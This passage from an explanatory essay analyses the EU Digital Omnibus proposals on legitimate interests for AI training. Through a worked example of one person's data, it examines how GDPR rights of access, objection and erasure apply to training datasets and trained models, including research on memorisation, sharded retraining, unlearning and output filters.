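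The proposal then went through an erratic year of negotiations between member states' governments in the Council of the EU. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS gave a joint opinion on the package, which, according to Agence Europe (2026), favoured the idea behind Article 88c as long as it came with safeguards. Some governments were less supportive. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026) in March, Latvia objected that special rules for AI would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. For instance, the article would cover a bank that ranked its customers with AI but not one that did so with ordinary statistics.

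Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described a compromise text of 15 April in which member states explicitly rejected the Commission's proposed article on legitimate interest for AI. Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, reported that a draft of 21 May had new language suggesting that AI developers may rely on this ground. The new language was probably not yet a separate article. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) still criticized the Council for removing the AI provision, and said that what was left of the Commission's reforms had largely moved into recitals and EDPB guidance, neither of which binds as an article would.

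Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July, and in September a leaked Irish draft restored a full article, now numbered 88bis. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by the European federation of teachers' unions, urged governments to reject the article. Schrems warned of a data "land grab" in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). Ambassadors failed to reach agreement on 7 October but approved a revised text on 21 October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). The revised text is 179 pages long, and most of it covers other matters.

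Accounts differ on how Germany voted. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text. *AI* (noyb, 2026) says it passed "with the support of Germany". Rudl's account is more credible because it is more detailed, naming the three countries and citing government sources on what Germany wanted, including a prior impact assessment and looser rules on cookies. But he reports no German objection to training AI without consent, so noyb may be right that Germany supported that part of the package, even if it opposed the whole.

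The approved text is only the Council's negotiating position. Talks can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. The table compares the Commission's proposal and the Council's position with current law.

| | GDPR in December 2026 | Commission's Article 88c and related changes | Council's Article 88bis and related changes |
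|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ground for training | Legitimate interests can apply, through interpretation of Article 6(1)(f) | The GDPR would expressly name AI development and operation | The GDPR would expressly name AI development and operation |
| Right to object | The person gives reasons particular to them, and the controller may refuse on compelling grounds | Unconditional | The existing right in Article 21 |
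| Special-category data | Banned unless an existing exception applies | New exception where removing leftover data is not feasible | New exception for incidental leftovers, with a duty to delete them when found or, failing that, keep them out of outputs |

### Blanket permission or codification?

noyb reads Article 88bis as a general licence. On its account, companies could use almost any personal data "in the context of AI", including old chats and data about people who have never been their customers, and the law would simply assume that their interest prevails. The Council did add references to Article 21 and to Article 24, which requires controllers to put proper compliance measures in place. noyb dismisses these as safeguards because both articles would apply anyway. Schrems calls the result "digital expropriation".

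Others find a much smaller change. The industry group EAIF (2026) said the Commission's version of the article clarifies that developers may rely on legitimate interests. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German AI website's analysis of the Council text, notes that developers already use this ground and that the new article would end legal dispute about it. Cornelißen argues that the balancing test survives because Article 88bis refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains the test. IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, published when the Council was thinking of dropping the article, noted that deleting it would merely preserve the legal position from before the Omnibus.

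The disagreement is over how many of the three steps the legislature would decide in advance. If Article 88bis only confirms that AI development can be a legitimate interest, it settles the easiest step, which developers rarely fail. A regulator would still assess necessity and balancing, and could still stop a company that scraped a children's forum. If the article also means that the interest normally prevails, a regulator would have little left to examine.

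The reference to Article 6(1)(f) makes the narrower reading more convincing as a matter of law, since a legislature that wanted to abolish the balancing test would be unlikely to refer to the provision that contains it. But noyb's concern about the practical effect is reasonable. Regulators and judges would have to balance interests knowing that the EU had singled out AI for express approval, and developers would cite the article in every case. The article also covers the operation of AI systems, not just their training, so a company that added an AI feature to an old customer database could try to rely on it.

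Public opposition to the amendment is not always a reliable guide to how much it would change the law. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 64 per cent of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Ireland's financial sector opposed the proposal. Kitson describes it as letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent. Developers can often do that already, so some respondents may dislike the current law as much as the amendment.

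The Council's version would give people a weaker right to object than the Commission's. The Commission proposed an unconditional right, so a person could object without giving reasons and the developer could not refuse. The Council kept the conditional right in Article 21. Cornelißen reads the Council text as extending that right to AI processing on any legal ground, but this would add nothing for people in scraped datasets, because the legal ground there is nearly always legitimate interests, which Article 21 already covers.

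### Included by default

Under current law and both proposals, a developer that passes the legitimate-interests test can use the data of people who do nothing. If none of a forum's 10,000 members acts, the developer can use all their posts, whereas it could use none if it needed consent. Most people will do nothing, if only because they have never heard of the developer.

Forum members who want to opt out must learn that the training is planned, identify the company, find its form and, unless the company offers more than the law requires, explain why their situation is special. They must repeat this for every developer that copied the forum. Members also can't reverse the default collectively. If 9,000 of them voted against training, the vote would not count as 9,000 objections, though a careful developer ought to weigh it in its balancing test as evidence of what members expect.

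## Using the rights against a training dataset

Suppose Marta has a public account in her own name on a social media platform. Her friend Jonas has posted a photo on his page there that shows her in a hospital bed. In 2015, when she was sixteen, she wrote a long forum post under the username "nightheron" about her parents' divorce and the family bakery. The platform now plans to train a model on its users' public posts and pictures, and a separate developer has scraped the forum for the same purpose. Both rely on legitimate interests, so neither has to ask Marta first. She wants to know what they hold about her and to keep some of it out of training.

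### Learning about the training

The platform has Marta's email address and should use it to tell her about its plans. Under the CNIL's *Informing data subjects* (2026), a company that reuses its customers' data and still has their email addresses should always inform them individually. But the message will describe the plans in general terms. Nobody has to tell Marta about the photo, so she has to work out that the plans cover a picture on Jonas's page.

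The forum developer has never dealt with her and will probably rely on Article 14(5)(b), which allows a public notice, usually on the developer's website, where contacting people individually would be impossible or disproportionate. To use this exception, the developer has to weigh the intrusion into people's privacy against the burden of contacting them, and document the result. Missing or outdated contact details, a large number of people and high costs all strengthen its case.

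The CNIL does not accept that a dataset's size alone excuses a developer from notifying people individually. But it expects individual notice to be disproportionate in most cases where a developer lawfully collects low-risk data from many websites to train a language model, provided the people concerned know that the data is public. The exception also makes sense on privacy grounds for posts like Marta's, because the developer would have to find out who nightheron is before writing to her, and that might intrude on her more than the scraping did. However, the exception is broad enough that the CNIL would accept a general notice from researchers who use freely accessible profile photographs to develop a deepfake algorithm.

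Marta will therefore learn about the scraping only if she happens to read the website of a company she may never have heard of. Even then, she may not be able to tell whether her data was included. A developer that used only a few sources should normally name them, but one that used many can list categories of site, as OpenAI did in its training summary, and perhaps name a few typical sites.

She also needs time to act. The CNIL encourages developers to wait before training on particularly sensitive data, but it calls this good practice and does not require it.

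### Asking for a copy

Marta can hardly object to the use of a post if she doesn't know the developer has it, so her next step is an access request under Article 15. The company has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex. According to the CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), she is entitled to a free copy of all the data about her, including extracts from the training dataset if she needs them to use her other rights. The CNIL also recommends providing any attached labels and metadata. The company may withhold some material to protect trade secrets, intellectual property or other people. Marta's forum post describes her parents, for example, and the photo might show another patient.

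Article 11 is the main obstacle to Marta's request about the forum post. The developer has an enormous body of text and no list of the people in it. If it does not need to know who they are, and can show that it cannot pick out Marta, it may tell her so and decline her request. It does not have to keep usernames, faces or the dataset itself just to answer possible future requests. Requiring companies to store more identifying details to answer privacy requests would partly defeat the purpose.

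Marta can overcome this refusal by supplying more information. The GDPR doesn't prescribe a form for it, so she might send her old username, a picture or the address of the web page. The CNIL gives the example of a developer whose text collection is too large to search by keyword. The developer could ask for the page's address and look it up in an index of the addresses it scraped, much as people can with Common Crawl. The developer may demand proof that the data is hers only if it has reasonable doubts, and it may use the extra information only to handle her request.

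This procedure works only if Marta remembers the post, can still find the page, and reveals that she is nightheron, which the developer did not previously know. The developer must also have kept the addresses. In its 2024 guidance, the CNIL said that scrapers had to keep the domain names and full addresses of the pages they copied, so that they could pass them on to people who asked. The January 2026 version dropped that requirement. Developers must still document their sources adequately, but keeping every address is now only one way to do so, and a developer that cannot trace Marta's post may instead describe all the sources it used. The change reduces developers' costs, but it also allows them to answer "we can't tell" more often.

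Lokke Moerel, a professor at Tilburg University, doubts that searching for a document works even when the person supplies a copy. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Moerel points out that developers clean and rearrange text before training. The dataset may contain a document's contents but no longer in their original form, so it proves little if the developer reports no match. Images are easier to compare. If Marta has a copy of the hospital photo, a company can check it against its image collection, provided the company hasn't blurred the faces or altered the picture beyond recognition.

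### What Schrems won, and what he didn't

A platform will find it harder to claim that it cannot identify its own account holders. Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, had been trying since 2011 to get a full copy of his data from Facebook and took the company to court in 2014. According to noyb's *Austrian Supreme Court* (2025), Meta gave him only part of it and referred ordinary users to a download tool containing what Meta considered "relevant". In late 2025 the Austrian Supreme Court (2025) ordered Meta to give him all the personal data it had processed about him, in writing, free of charge and within fourteen days. Meta also had to state why it processed the data, who received it, and where it got any data that had not come from him.

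Because the platform must disclose where its data came from, a complete reply to Marta should include the photo and show that it came from Jonas, if the platform can connect the picture with her. Schrems won the right to know what others had supplied about him, but the Austrian Supreme Court dismissed his separate claim to bar Meta from using data obtained from third parties for its own purposes without his consent.

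The ruling gives only limited support for access to training data. It concerned a social network's records, and according to a news report on bbc.bm, the court assessed the situation as it stood in 2020. That was long before Meta announced its plans to train on European posts. According to noyb, Meta's trade-secret defence failed because the company had not argued it properly. A better-prepared developer might do better. Other users would benefit from the court's reasoning, but the order is in favour of Schrems alone.

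Schrems's case also took eleven years and went to the Austrian Supreme Court three times and the EU Court of Justice twice. noyb puts the costs at more than €200,000, and Schrems received €500 in damages. Marta needs an answer before the platform starts training, which may be weeks away.

### How the Digital Omnibus would change access

Since Marta doesn't know what the companies hold, her best option is to ask for everything. The Commission's proposal would make such a request easier to refuse. Under Article 12(5), controllers can already reject requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", or charge a fee for them. René Mahieu, in Verfassungsblog's *The Ominous Omnibus* (2025), explains that the Commission wants the same rule to cover requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". An accompanying recital would also treat overly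 broad requests as excessive. At present a controller may ask Marta to specify what she wants, but in the EDPB's view she can decline and insist on receiving everything.

The wording about purposes could merely confirm that companies may refuse abusive requests, or it could make any request for a purpose other than data protection abusive. On the second reading, an employer could refuse a request from a worker who wanted evidence for a dismissal case. That would reverse the position of the EU Court of Justice, which held in a dispute over medical records that a person's reasons for asking are irrelevant. Mahieu traces the proposal to requests from industry bodies, including German landlords who complained that tenants used access requests to seek rent reductions. The burden on landlords is real, but Mahieu's counterexamples are stronger, including women in Slovakia who sought their medical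 files to prove that doctors had sterilised them against their will.

Courts can already deal with blatant abuse, as the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) shows. A man in Austria subscribed to a German optician's newsletter, sent an access request thirteen days later, and demanded at least €1,000 when the optician refused. The court held that a company can reject even a first request if it proves that the person made it to artificially create grounds for compensation rather than to check how the company used their data. Because the company must prove this, Marta, who has a genuine reason to ask, has little to fear from the judgment.

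In their joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) supported clearer rules on abuse but opposed including a purpose other than data protection in the definition. The Council's position of October 2026 would also make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, though Cornelißen notes that the Council's press release leaves open how much easier.

A study for the European Trade Union Institute tried to estimate the effect of the Commission's amendments by applying them to four past workplace disputes. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the study concluded workers would have to make more specific requests, contest more refusals and seek legal help more often. The study is a legal thought experiment from a body close to the unions, so it shows which arguments companies would gain but not how often those arguments would succeed.

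A new Article 25a in the Council's text could matter more for training data. It would provide that pseudonymised data, in which codes or similar substitutes replace identifying details, is not personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it. Suppose the forum's owner replaced usernames with codes and sold the posts to a developer. Today Marta could try to overcome Article 11 by sending the developer extra details. Under the new article, if the developer could not identify her, it would hold no personal data about her, and she would have no GDPR rights against it. But replacing her username might not be enough, because the divorce and the bakery in her post could still identify her.

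### Objecting and deleting

Marta's own account is the easiest item to keep out of training. If the platform offers an unconditional objection form, as Meta did in 2025, she can fill it in and the platform can exclude everything she has posted. Her objection won't necessarily cover the photo on Jonas's page, and making her profile private doesn't protect it. Unless she identifies the photo and objects to its use, its inclusion depends on what Jonas chooses for his own account.

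To keep out the forum post, she has to rely on Article 21 and give reasons related to her own situation. The CNIL's 2024 guidance mentioned compromising photographs and statements someone made online as a minor, so she has good grounds for both items. The developer would struggle to show compelling reasons for keeping one teenager's post among billions, since the model would hardly be worse without it, so its better defence is that it cannot find the post.

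While the developer considers her objection, Marta can demand under Article 18 that it restrict its use of the post. This is valuable if training is about to begin, because a decision in her favour a month later would come too late for that model.

Like the EDPB, the CNIL suggests that scrapers could keep a "rejection list", so that people can object before a developer collects any data. The Commission proposed a new right to object for AI, but the EDPB and EDPS would prefer an amendment to Article 21 itself, according to Clifford Chance (2026).

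Article 17 allows erasure only on specific grounds. One is a successful objection, which would let Marta have the forum post deleted. She has a more direct route for the photo, because it reveals information about her health and she did not publish it herself. The CNIL gives a nearly identical example, in which a person alerts a company that it holds sensitive data about her and no exception in Article 9 justifies keeping it. The Cologne court thought that the ban on sensitive data applied to Meta's training only after such a request. According to noyb, the Austrian judges were stricter and refused to let Meta avoid Article 9 by arguing that it could not separate sensitive data from the rest. Marta should succeed under either approach once she has identified the photo.

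Deleting one copy may achieve little if there are others. Under Article 19, a developer that shared its dataset must tell the recipients about the deletion unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The CNIL suggests logging downloads and writing a duty to pass on deletions into the dataset's licence. If people have downloaded an open dataset without registering, the developer won't know whom to tell. Marta's original post also remains on the forum, and the developer may scrape it again unless it keeps a record of her objection. She would have to ask the forum to remove the post as well, and that would not affect copies already made.

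### Correcting and moving data

Rectification under Article 16 is mainly useful for labels. If an annotator tagged the hospital photo "drug overdose" when Marta had appendicitis, she can have the tag corrected. The right is less useful for the forum post she wrote at sixteen, which may embarrass her now but accurately records what she wrote.

The right to portability in Article 20 covers only data that a person has provided, and only where the controller relies on consent or a contract. Marta can probably download her own posts in a reusable format, because the platform normally hosts them under its contract with her. She can't use Article 20 to get the training copy, because the platform relies on legitimate interests for that. The right also doesn't help with the photo, which came from Jonas, or with data held by the forum developer, which never had a contract with her.

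### Before and after training starts

Once training begins, people can still make the same requests about the dataset if the company has kept it, but those requests do not by themselves change what the model has learned. The CNIL therefore recommends that companies say whether they are acting on the dataset, the model or both, so that people don't mistake a deletion from one for a deletion from the other.

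| Request | Her own account | Jonas's photo | Her forum post | After training starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Message from the platform | Only the general wording of that message | Usually a notice on the developer's website | Too late to keep data out of this model |
| Access | Full copy | Included if the platform can link it to her | Available if she helps the developer find it | Available while the dataset exists |
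| Objection | Easy if there is a form | She must point out the photo | She must locate the post and give reasons | Keeps data out of later training |
| Erasure | After a successful objection | Strong case, since it shows health data | After a successful objection | Removes the item from the dataset only |
| Rectification | Wrong facts or labels | Wrong labels | Wrong labels | Corrects the dataset only |
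| Portability | Her posts, but not the training copy | Not available | Not available | No difference |

### Who uses these rights

The best-documented successes come from campaigners and organised groups. According to Mahieu, who has studied how access works in practice, the charity Privacy International used access requests to expose abuses by data brokers, which led regulators to impose a large fine. Uber drivers used them to learn how the company's software managed their work. The right of access can uncover misconduct, but these groups had expertise or support that Marta lacks, and none of them was trying to remove a post from a language model's dataset. Mahieu says that weak enforcement and non-compliance by companies keep the right from reaching its potential.

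Moerel goes further and says that people "do not understand and will not exercise" their data subject rights. The article supports this with neither a survey of awareness nor a count of objections. The CNIL's guidance has no such figures either, and reports no test of how developers reply to requests. The prediction is plausible, since Marta has to find out so much before she can send even one useful request, but neither side of the debate has measured how many people get that far.

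### Are the rights irrelevant to language models?

Moerel argues that regulators contradict themselves by expecting developers to strip personal data from training text as thoroughly as possible and then answer requests about whatever is left. If developers strip the data well, answering requests achieves little, and keeping detailed records so that people can find their data could even undo the anonymisation. Deleting a post from the dataset doesn't change an existing model, and may not noticeably change what the next one produces. A rejection list also shifts the work to individuals, and anyone who doesn't sign up stays in the training data. Moerel would rather have developers anonymise data about private people and block personal information in a chatbot's answers, with regulators checking how well they do it.

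The CNIL considers requests to access, correct or delete data in a training dataset comparable to requests about other large datasets. It uses the phrase "unprecedented difficulties" only for requests about the model itself. It also allows companies to take cost and complexity into account, which makes the duties lighter than Moerel's description suggests.

Moerel's case is strongest for scraped text about people who don't know that a developer holds it. It is weaker when a person knows of a particular item and makes a request before training, because the permanence of an existing model is then no reason to refuse. Moerel also concedes that developers cannot remove all personal data without ruining the text for training, so Marta's story about the divorce and the bakery will probably survive the filters. Blocking a chatbot's answers doesn't make requests unnecessary, because Moerel expects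 private individuals to ask for a block when the filters fail.

The underlying disagreement is about what the rights are for. If they exist to stop a chatbot from revealing Marta's illness, a reliable output filter may protect her better than a search through billions of documents. But a filter doesn't help if the rights exist to let her decide whether a company uses her teenage writing at all, as the German idea of informational self-determination implies, because the company has still used it.

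## Removing one person from a trained model

Marta's objection may reach the forum developer after training has finished. Deleting her post from the dataset would then leave the model unchanged. What else she can ask for depends on how much of the post remains in the model, which is hard to find out.

### What training leaves behind

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Each bad prediction slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. A large model has billions of them. Marta's post changed many weights by tiny amounts, and other documents then changed the same weights again. In its 2024 guidance, the CNIL describes each item's contribution as "diffuse" and considers it generally impossible, for now, to identify the weights that correspond to a particular person. Some simpler models are exceptions because they store certain training examples outright.

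Most of what remains is therefore a faint statistical influence. The post made the model very slightly better at predicting how teenagers write about divorce. But a model sometimes also memorises a passage, which means it retains the text closely enough to reproduce it. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, lists several definitions of memorisation, some requiring an exact match and others accepting an approximate one. One of the stricter definitions counts only text that appears in no more than a set number of training documents. This definition is the closest to Marta's situation because her post probably appears once, and models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in the dataset.

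### How much models memorise

The highest rates come from famous books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel and *1984* almost entirely. Large parts of a book can also be extracted from commercial systems, despite their safeguards. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) extracted 76.8 per cent of the same Harry Potter novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from xAI's Grok 3, although most of its experiments yielded 10 per cent of a book or less.

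Rates for personal details are lower, and researchers disagree about what they mean. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, checked 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile, a public training dataset. Given the text just before each item, Pythia-6.9b, a model with 6.9 billion weights, reproduced 13.6 per cent of them exactly. The smallest model they tested reproduced 2.7 per cent. Pythia-6.9b reproduced almost 20 per cent of the email addresses but about 3 per cent of the ordinary US phone numbers.

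Some of those successes may be good guesses. If a web page mentions Anna Berg and the name of her employer, a model can work out her email address without having memorised it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the surrounding text revealed in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* Across 32 languages, the model mGPT3-13B reproduced 1.08 per cent of email addresses and 0.23 per cent of phone numbers. On average, about 90 per cent of each correctly reproduced address overlapped with the prompt, compared with 50 per cent for the ones it missed. In cases with few such hints, the success rate fell almost to zero.

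Subramani and colleagues did not control for hints in this way, so 13.6 per cent probably overstates memorisation. Guessing is a less convincing explanation for the 14 per cent of IP addresses that Pythia-6.9b reproduced, since a person's name gives no clue to an IP address. However, some of those addresses may have appeared earlier in the same document.

A model can also invent details that look real. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) therefore counts an email address or phone number as leaked only if it matches one in the training data, which included emails from the energy company Enron. That is the right way to measure memorisation, but the GDPR may still apply to an invented detail. The CNIL treats a chatbot's statement about an identifiable person as personal data even if it is false.

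Other facts are harder to test for than addresses, because a model may express them in many ways. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested 15 models on facts about 200 people, such as their occupation and birthplace. Llama 3.1-8B ranked the true answer above 100 false ones in 38.8 per cent of tests for well-known people and 22.4 per cent for lesser-known people. The figure for well-known people rose above 80 per cent when a fact counted as memorised if any one phrasing of the question put the true answer first. Even the lesser-known people had entries in Wikidata, a public database, so most of them were probably easier to find online than Marta.

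*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) reports studies with 303 ordinary EU residents. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced 11 of 50 personal features, including gender, hair colour and languages, with at least 60 per cent accuracy. A model can often infer these from a name, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4o had memorised anything about the participants. The difference between inference and memorisation may matter less to them than to engineers, since 72 per cent wanted control over what models associate with their names.

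All these models are older than the leading systems of late 2026. Researchers often choose Pythia and mGPT because their training data is public, so anyone can check whether it contains a particular item. Subramani and colleagues found that larger models generally repeated more, but developers can also reduce memorisation during training. The developers of Apertus, an openly available model, put passages from old books into its training data up to 128 times. They also left some tokens out of the training signal, so that the model was never trained to predict a passage in full. *Apertus* (2025) reports that versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights reproduced these passages no better than passages that were not in the training data. The test covered only exact wording, so it does not show whether the model would still learn that Marta's parents divorced.

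### Does a model contain personal data?

If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, so Marta has no right to have anything removed from it. Hamburg's supervisory authority took the view that language models in general are anonymous in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (HmbBfDI, 2024). As G'sell summarises it, the authority argues that the tokens and numbers inside a model do not meaningfully correspond to information about identifiable people. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) quotes the authority's finding that a model lacks a "direct, targeted association to individuals".

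On this view, people could still exercise their rights to information, correction and deletion over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*. The law firm MoFo (2024), which attributes the same position to Denmark's authority, says another consequence is that a developer's breach of the GDPR while training a model would not make it unlawful to use the model afterwards.

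In its December 2024 opinion, the EDPB said regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Under the opinion, there must be an "insignificant" likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training dataset directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that the model would reveal such data in response to queries, whether or not the user was trying to obtain it. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

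Hamburg's point about tokens is weaker than it seems. No single byte of a compressed photograph shows a face, but software can restore the picture from all the bytes together. Cooper and colleagues say it is uncontroversial among machine-learning researchers that when a model reproduces a passage from its training data, this is evidence that the model stores the passage. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has also said that language models can reproduce personal information word for word. In a copyright case between the music-rights society GEMA and OpenAI, a German court found that a memorised work inside a model can be an infringing copy. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues. The court was applying copyright law rather than the GDPR, but its finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model stores only abstract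 patterns.

*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) goes to the other extreme and argues that language models are personal data. The EDPB's approach fits the measurements better than either general rule, because models like Apertus and Llama 3.1 70B differ so much in what they retain. Its weakness is that it sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses, counting repeats. A model that could reproduce just 1 per cent of them would hold about 126,000. A developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether that is significant, depending on whether they look at the percentage or the number of addresses.

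Even if the GDPR applies to the model, the developer may again be able to rely on Article 11 by showing that it cannot identify Marta in the model. If she supplies more details, the CNIL recommends that the developer test the model with a set of prepared questions. If the results neither confirm nor exclude memorisation, the CNIL recommends telling her that the model may have memorised data about her, so she could complete the whole procedure without learning whether it has.

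### Retraining in whole or in part

The surest way to remove Marta's post is to delete it from the dataset and train a new model from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that data a model was never trained on cannot have affected its weights. This guarantee covers only the copies that the developer finds and deletes. Retraining is also expensive. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* reports that the energy alone for training a large language model can cost several million dollars.

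The CNIL nevertheless expects a developer that still has its dataset to consider retraining, unless this would disproportionately affect the developer's rights, such as its freedom to conduct a business. Whether retraining is proportionate depends largely on how sensitive the data is and how much harm its disclosure could do, so Marta would have a better case over the hospital photo than over the bakery. The developer may handle many requests in one periodic retraining and should then give its users the updated model. But the three-month limit for complex requests may be too short to retrain a large model.

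Engineers have tried to reduce the computation that deletion requires by planning for it before training starts. The best-known method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed. The developer divides the dataset into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. If Marta's post is in the seventh shard, the developer has to retrain only the seventh model. The developer can reduce the work further by training on each shard in slices and saving a copy of the model after each slice. Retraining can then start from the last copy made before the model used her post. Since the other models never used the post, the guarantee that its influence is gone is as strong as with full retraining.

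The amount of retraining that sharding avoids shrinks quickly as deletion requests accumulate. Suppose there are S shards of equal size and k people request deletion, each with data in one randomly chosen shard. A given shard is unaffected by one request with probability 1 − 1/S, and by all k requests with probability (1 − 1/S)^k. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^k).

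| Requests handled together | Expected retraining with 20 shards | Expected retraining with 1,000 shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 shard (5%) | 1 shard (0.1%) |
| 10 | 8.0 shards (40%) | 10.0 shards (1%) |
| 100 | 19.9 shards (99%) | 95.2 shards (10%) |
| 1,000 | 20.0 shards (100%) | 632.3 shards (63%) |

With 20 shards, a batch of 100 deletion requests means retraining practically everything. Handling the requests one at a time would be worse, because 100 retrainings of a twentieth of the system equal five complete trainings. Using 1,000 shards helps, but each model then learns from only a thousandth of the data and is likely to perform worse. If a person's posts are spread over several shards, a single request requires several retrainings.

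Sharding therefore suits a system that receives occasional requests much better than one whose training data describes millions of people. Bogen and colleagues note that developers cannot apply such methods to a model they have already trained in the ordinary way, and that the methods are very expensive for models as large as today's chatbots.

### Adjusting the weights or filtering the answers

Approximate unlearning changes an existing model's weights to try to make it behave as if it had never trained on the chosen data. A developer might train the model further while penalising it for reproducing Marta's post, or edit the weights that seem to support a particular fact. For some simpler models, researchers can prove that the result is probably close to a model retrained without the data, under certain mathematical assumptions. Most methods for language models have no such proof, so developers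 have to rely on tests.

According to Staufer's 2025 review of earlier experiments, people could often recover supposedly forgotten information by training the model further or by using prompts designed to get around its restrictions. Confirming that a model has forgotten a fact is also difficult, because its knowledge of one thing is entangled with its knowledge of others. One benchmark in the review tests whether models can forget facts about public figures, such as their occupations and birth dates. Success on that benchmark would be weak evidence that a model could forget a private person who appears in one old forum post.

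The methods also require a list of what to forget. Marta can supply her post, but she can't list everything the model may have learned about her from other people's pages. Staufer designed the tests of 200 people partly to help produce such lists.

An output filter is a separate program that checks the chatbot's answers and blocks any that contain certain information, without changing the model's weights. Filtering is cheap and quick, and may be enough to stop most users from seeing a fact about Marta. But it only makes disclosure less likely, and the filter may need its own record of the information it must block. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filter out.

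Filters can also block much more than a person wants removed. G'sell describes a complaint from a man whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. He wanted ChatGPT to give the right date or none. OpenAI replied that the only effective solution was to block all personal data about him, which it considered an unjustified restriction on free expression because he was a public figure.

The law sometimes accepts hiding information as a substitute for deleting it. In 2019 the EU Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying data. The Digital Omnibus's exception for leftover sensitive data takes a similar approach. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026), the version the Council was discussing in mid-2026 would let a developer skip erasure only if it was impossible or manifestly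 disproportionate. The developer would then have to protect the data from further use, check regularly that its safeguards worked, and document the results. For a model that had already trained on the photo of Marta in hospital, a well-tested filter might satisfy that rule.

### Why unlearning falls short of what the law asks

Bogen and colleagues argue that people use the word "unlearning" for two separate aims, removing the effect of particular data from a model and stopping the model from producing particular content. Achieving one does not guarantee the other, and a legal request may call for either or both.

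They illustrate the first gap with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures were personal photographs that included the character. Similarly, a model retrained without Marta's post could still reveal the divorce, because her cousin had written about it elsewhere. The model might also infer facts about her from other people's data, or a user might supply them in a question.

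It is also unclear how much the developer should remove. If Marta asks for all pictures of herself, the request might cover only portraits, or also family photos and strangers' snapshots that show her walking past. With a narrow search, the developer will miss some of her data, but with a broad one, they will delete pictures that other people wanted to keep. Removing or suppressing data can also change how the model answers unrelated questions, in ways that are hard to predict.

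A filter has the opposite limitation, because it hides output without removing the data from the model. Bogen and colleagues point out that hiding output may be irrelevant to people who object that they did not consent, and that removing their data might be enough for them even if the model could still make inferences about them.

They conclude from this that unlearning is unlikely ever to deliver full legal compliance, and that judges and policymakers should assess developers on whether they make reasonable best efforts. The technical argument is convincing, but some of the gap between unlearning and compliance comes from reading too much into the law. Article 17 does not require a guarantee that no machine will ever produce the same fact again. Bogen and colleagues themselves acknowledge that lawyers still dispute whether and how Article 17 applies to trained models. If it requires only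 the removal of data the model has memorised, approximate methods could become good enough for many requests, provided someone can test them reliably.

### One person's share of a model

If Marta has written 20,000 tokens online (about 15,000 words) and a developer trains on a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, her text makes up about 1.3 parts per billion of the corpus. The corpus size is assumed but realistic, since OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion text tokens for GPT-6 Astra. If a million people who had each written as much as Marta withdrew their text, the corpus would shrink by about 0.13 per cent.

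A document's share of the training tokens is only a rough guide to its influence. Developers may train several times on sources they consider good, and an unusual document can matter more than another copy of a common one, especially if it contains facts that appear nowhere else. If Marta's post is the only page that connects the bakery with her parents' divorce, a model retrained without it has no source for that connection. But the model's ability to write grammatically or tell a convincing story about a family business will hardly change, because it comes from many other documents.

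Removing Marta's data can therefore protect her privacy without noticeably reducing the model's quality. If she wants the model to stop repeating her family's history, the developer has little reason to refuse on grounds of performance. But threatening to withdraw her text gives her no bargaining power, because the model works about as well without it.

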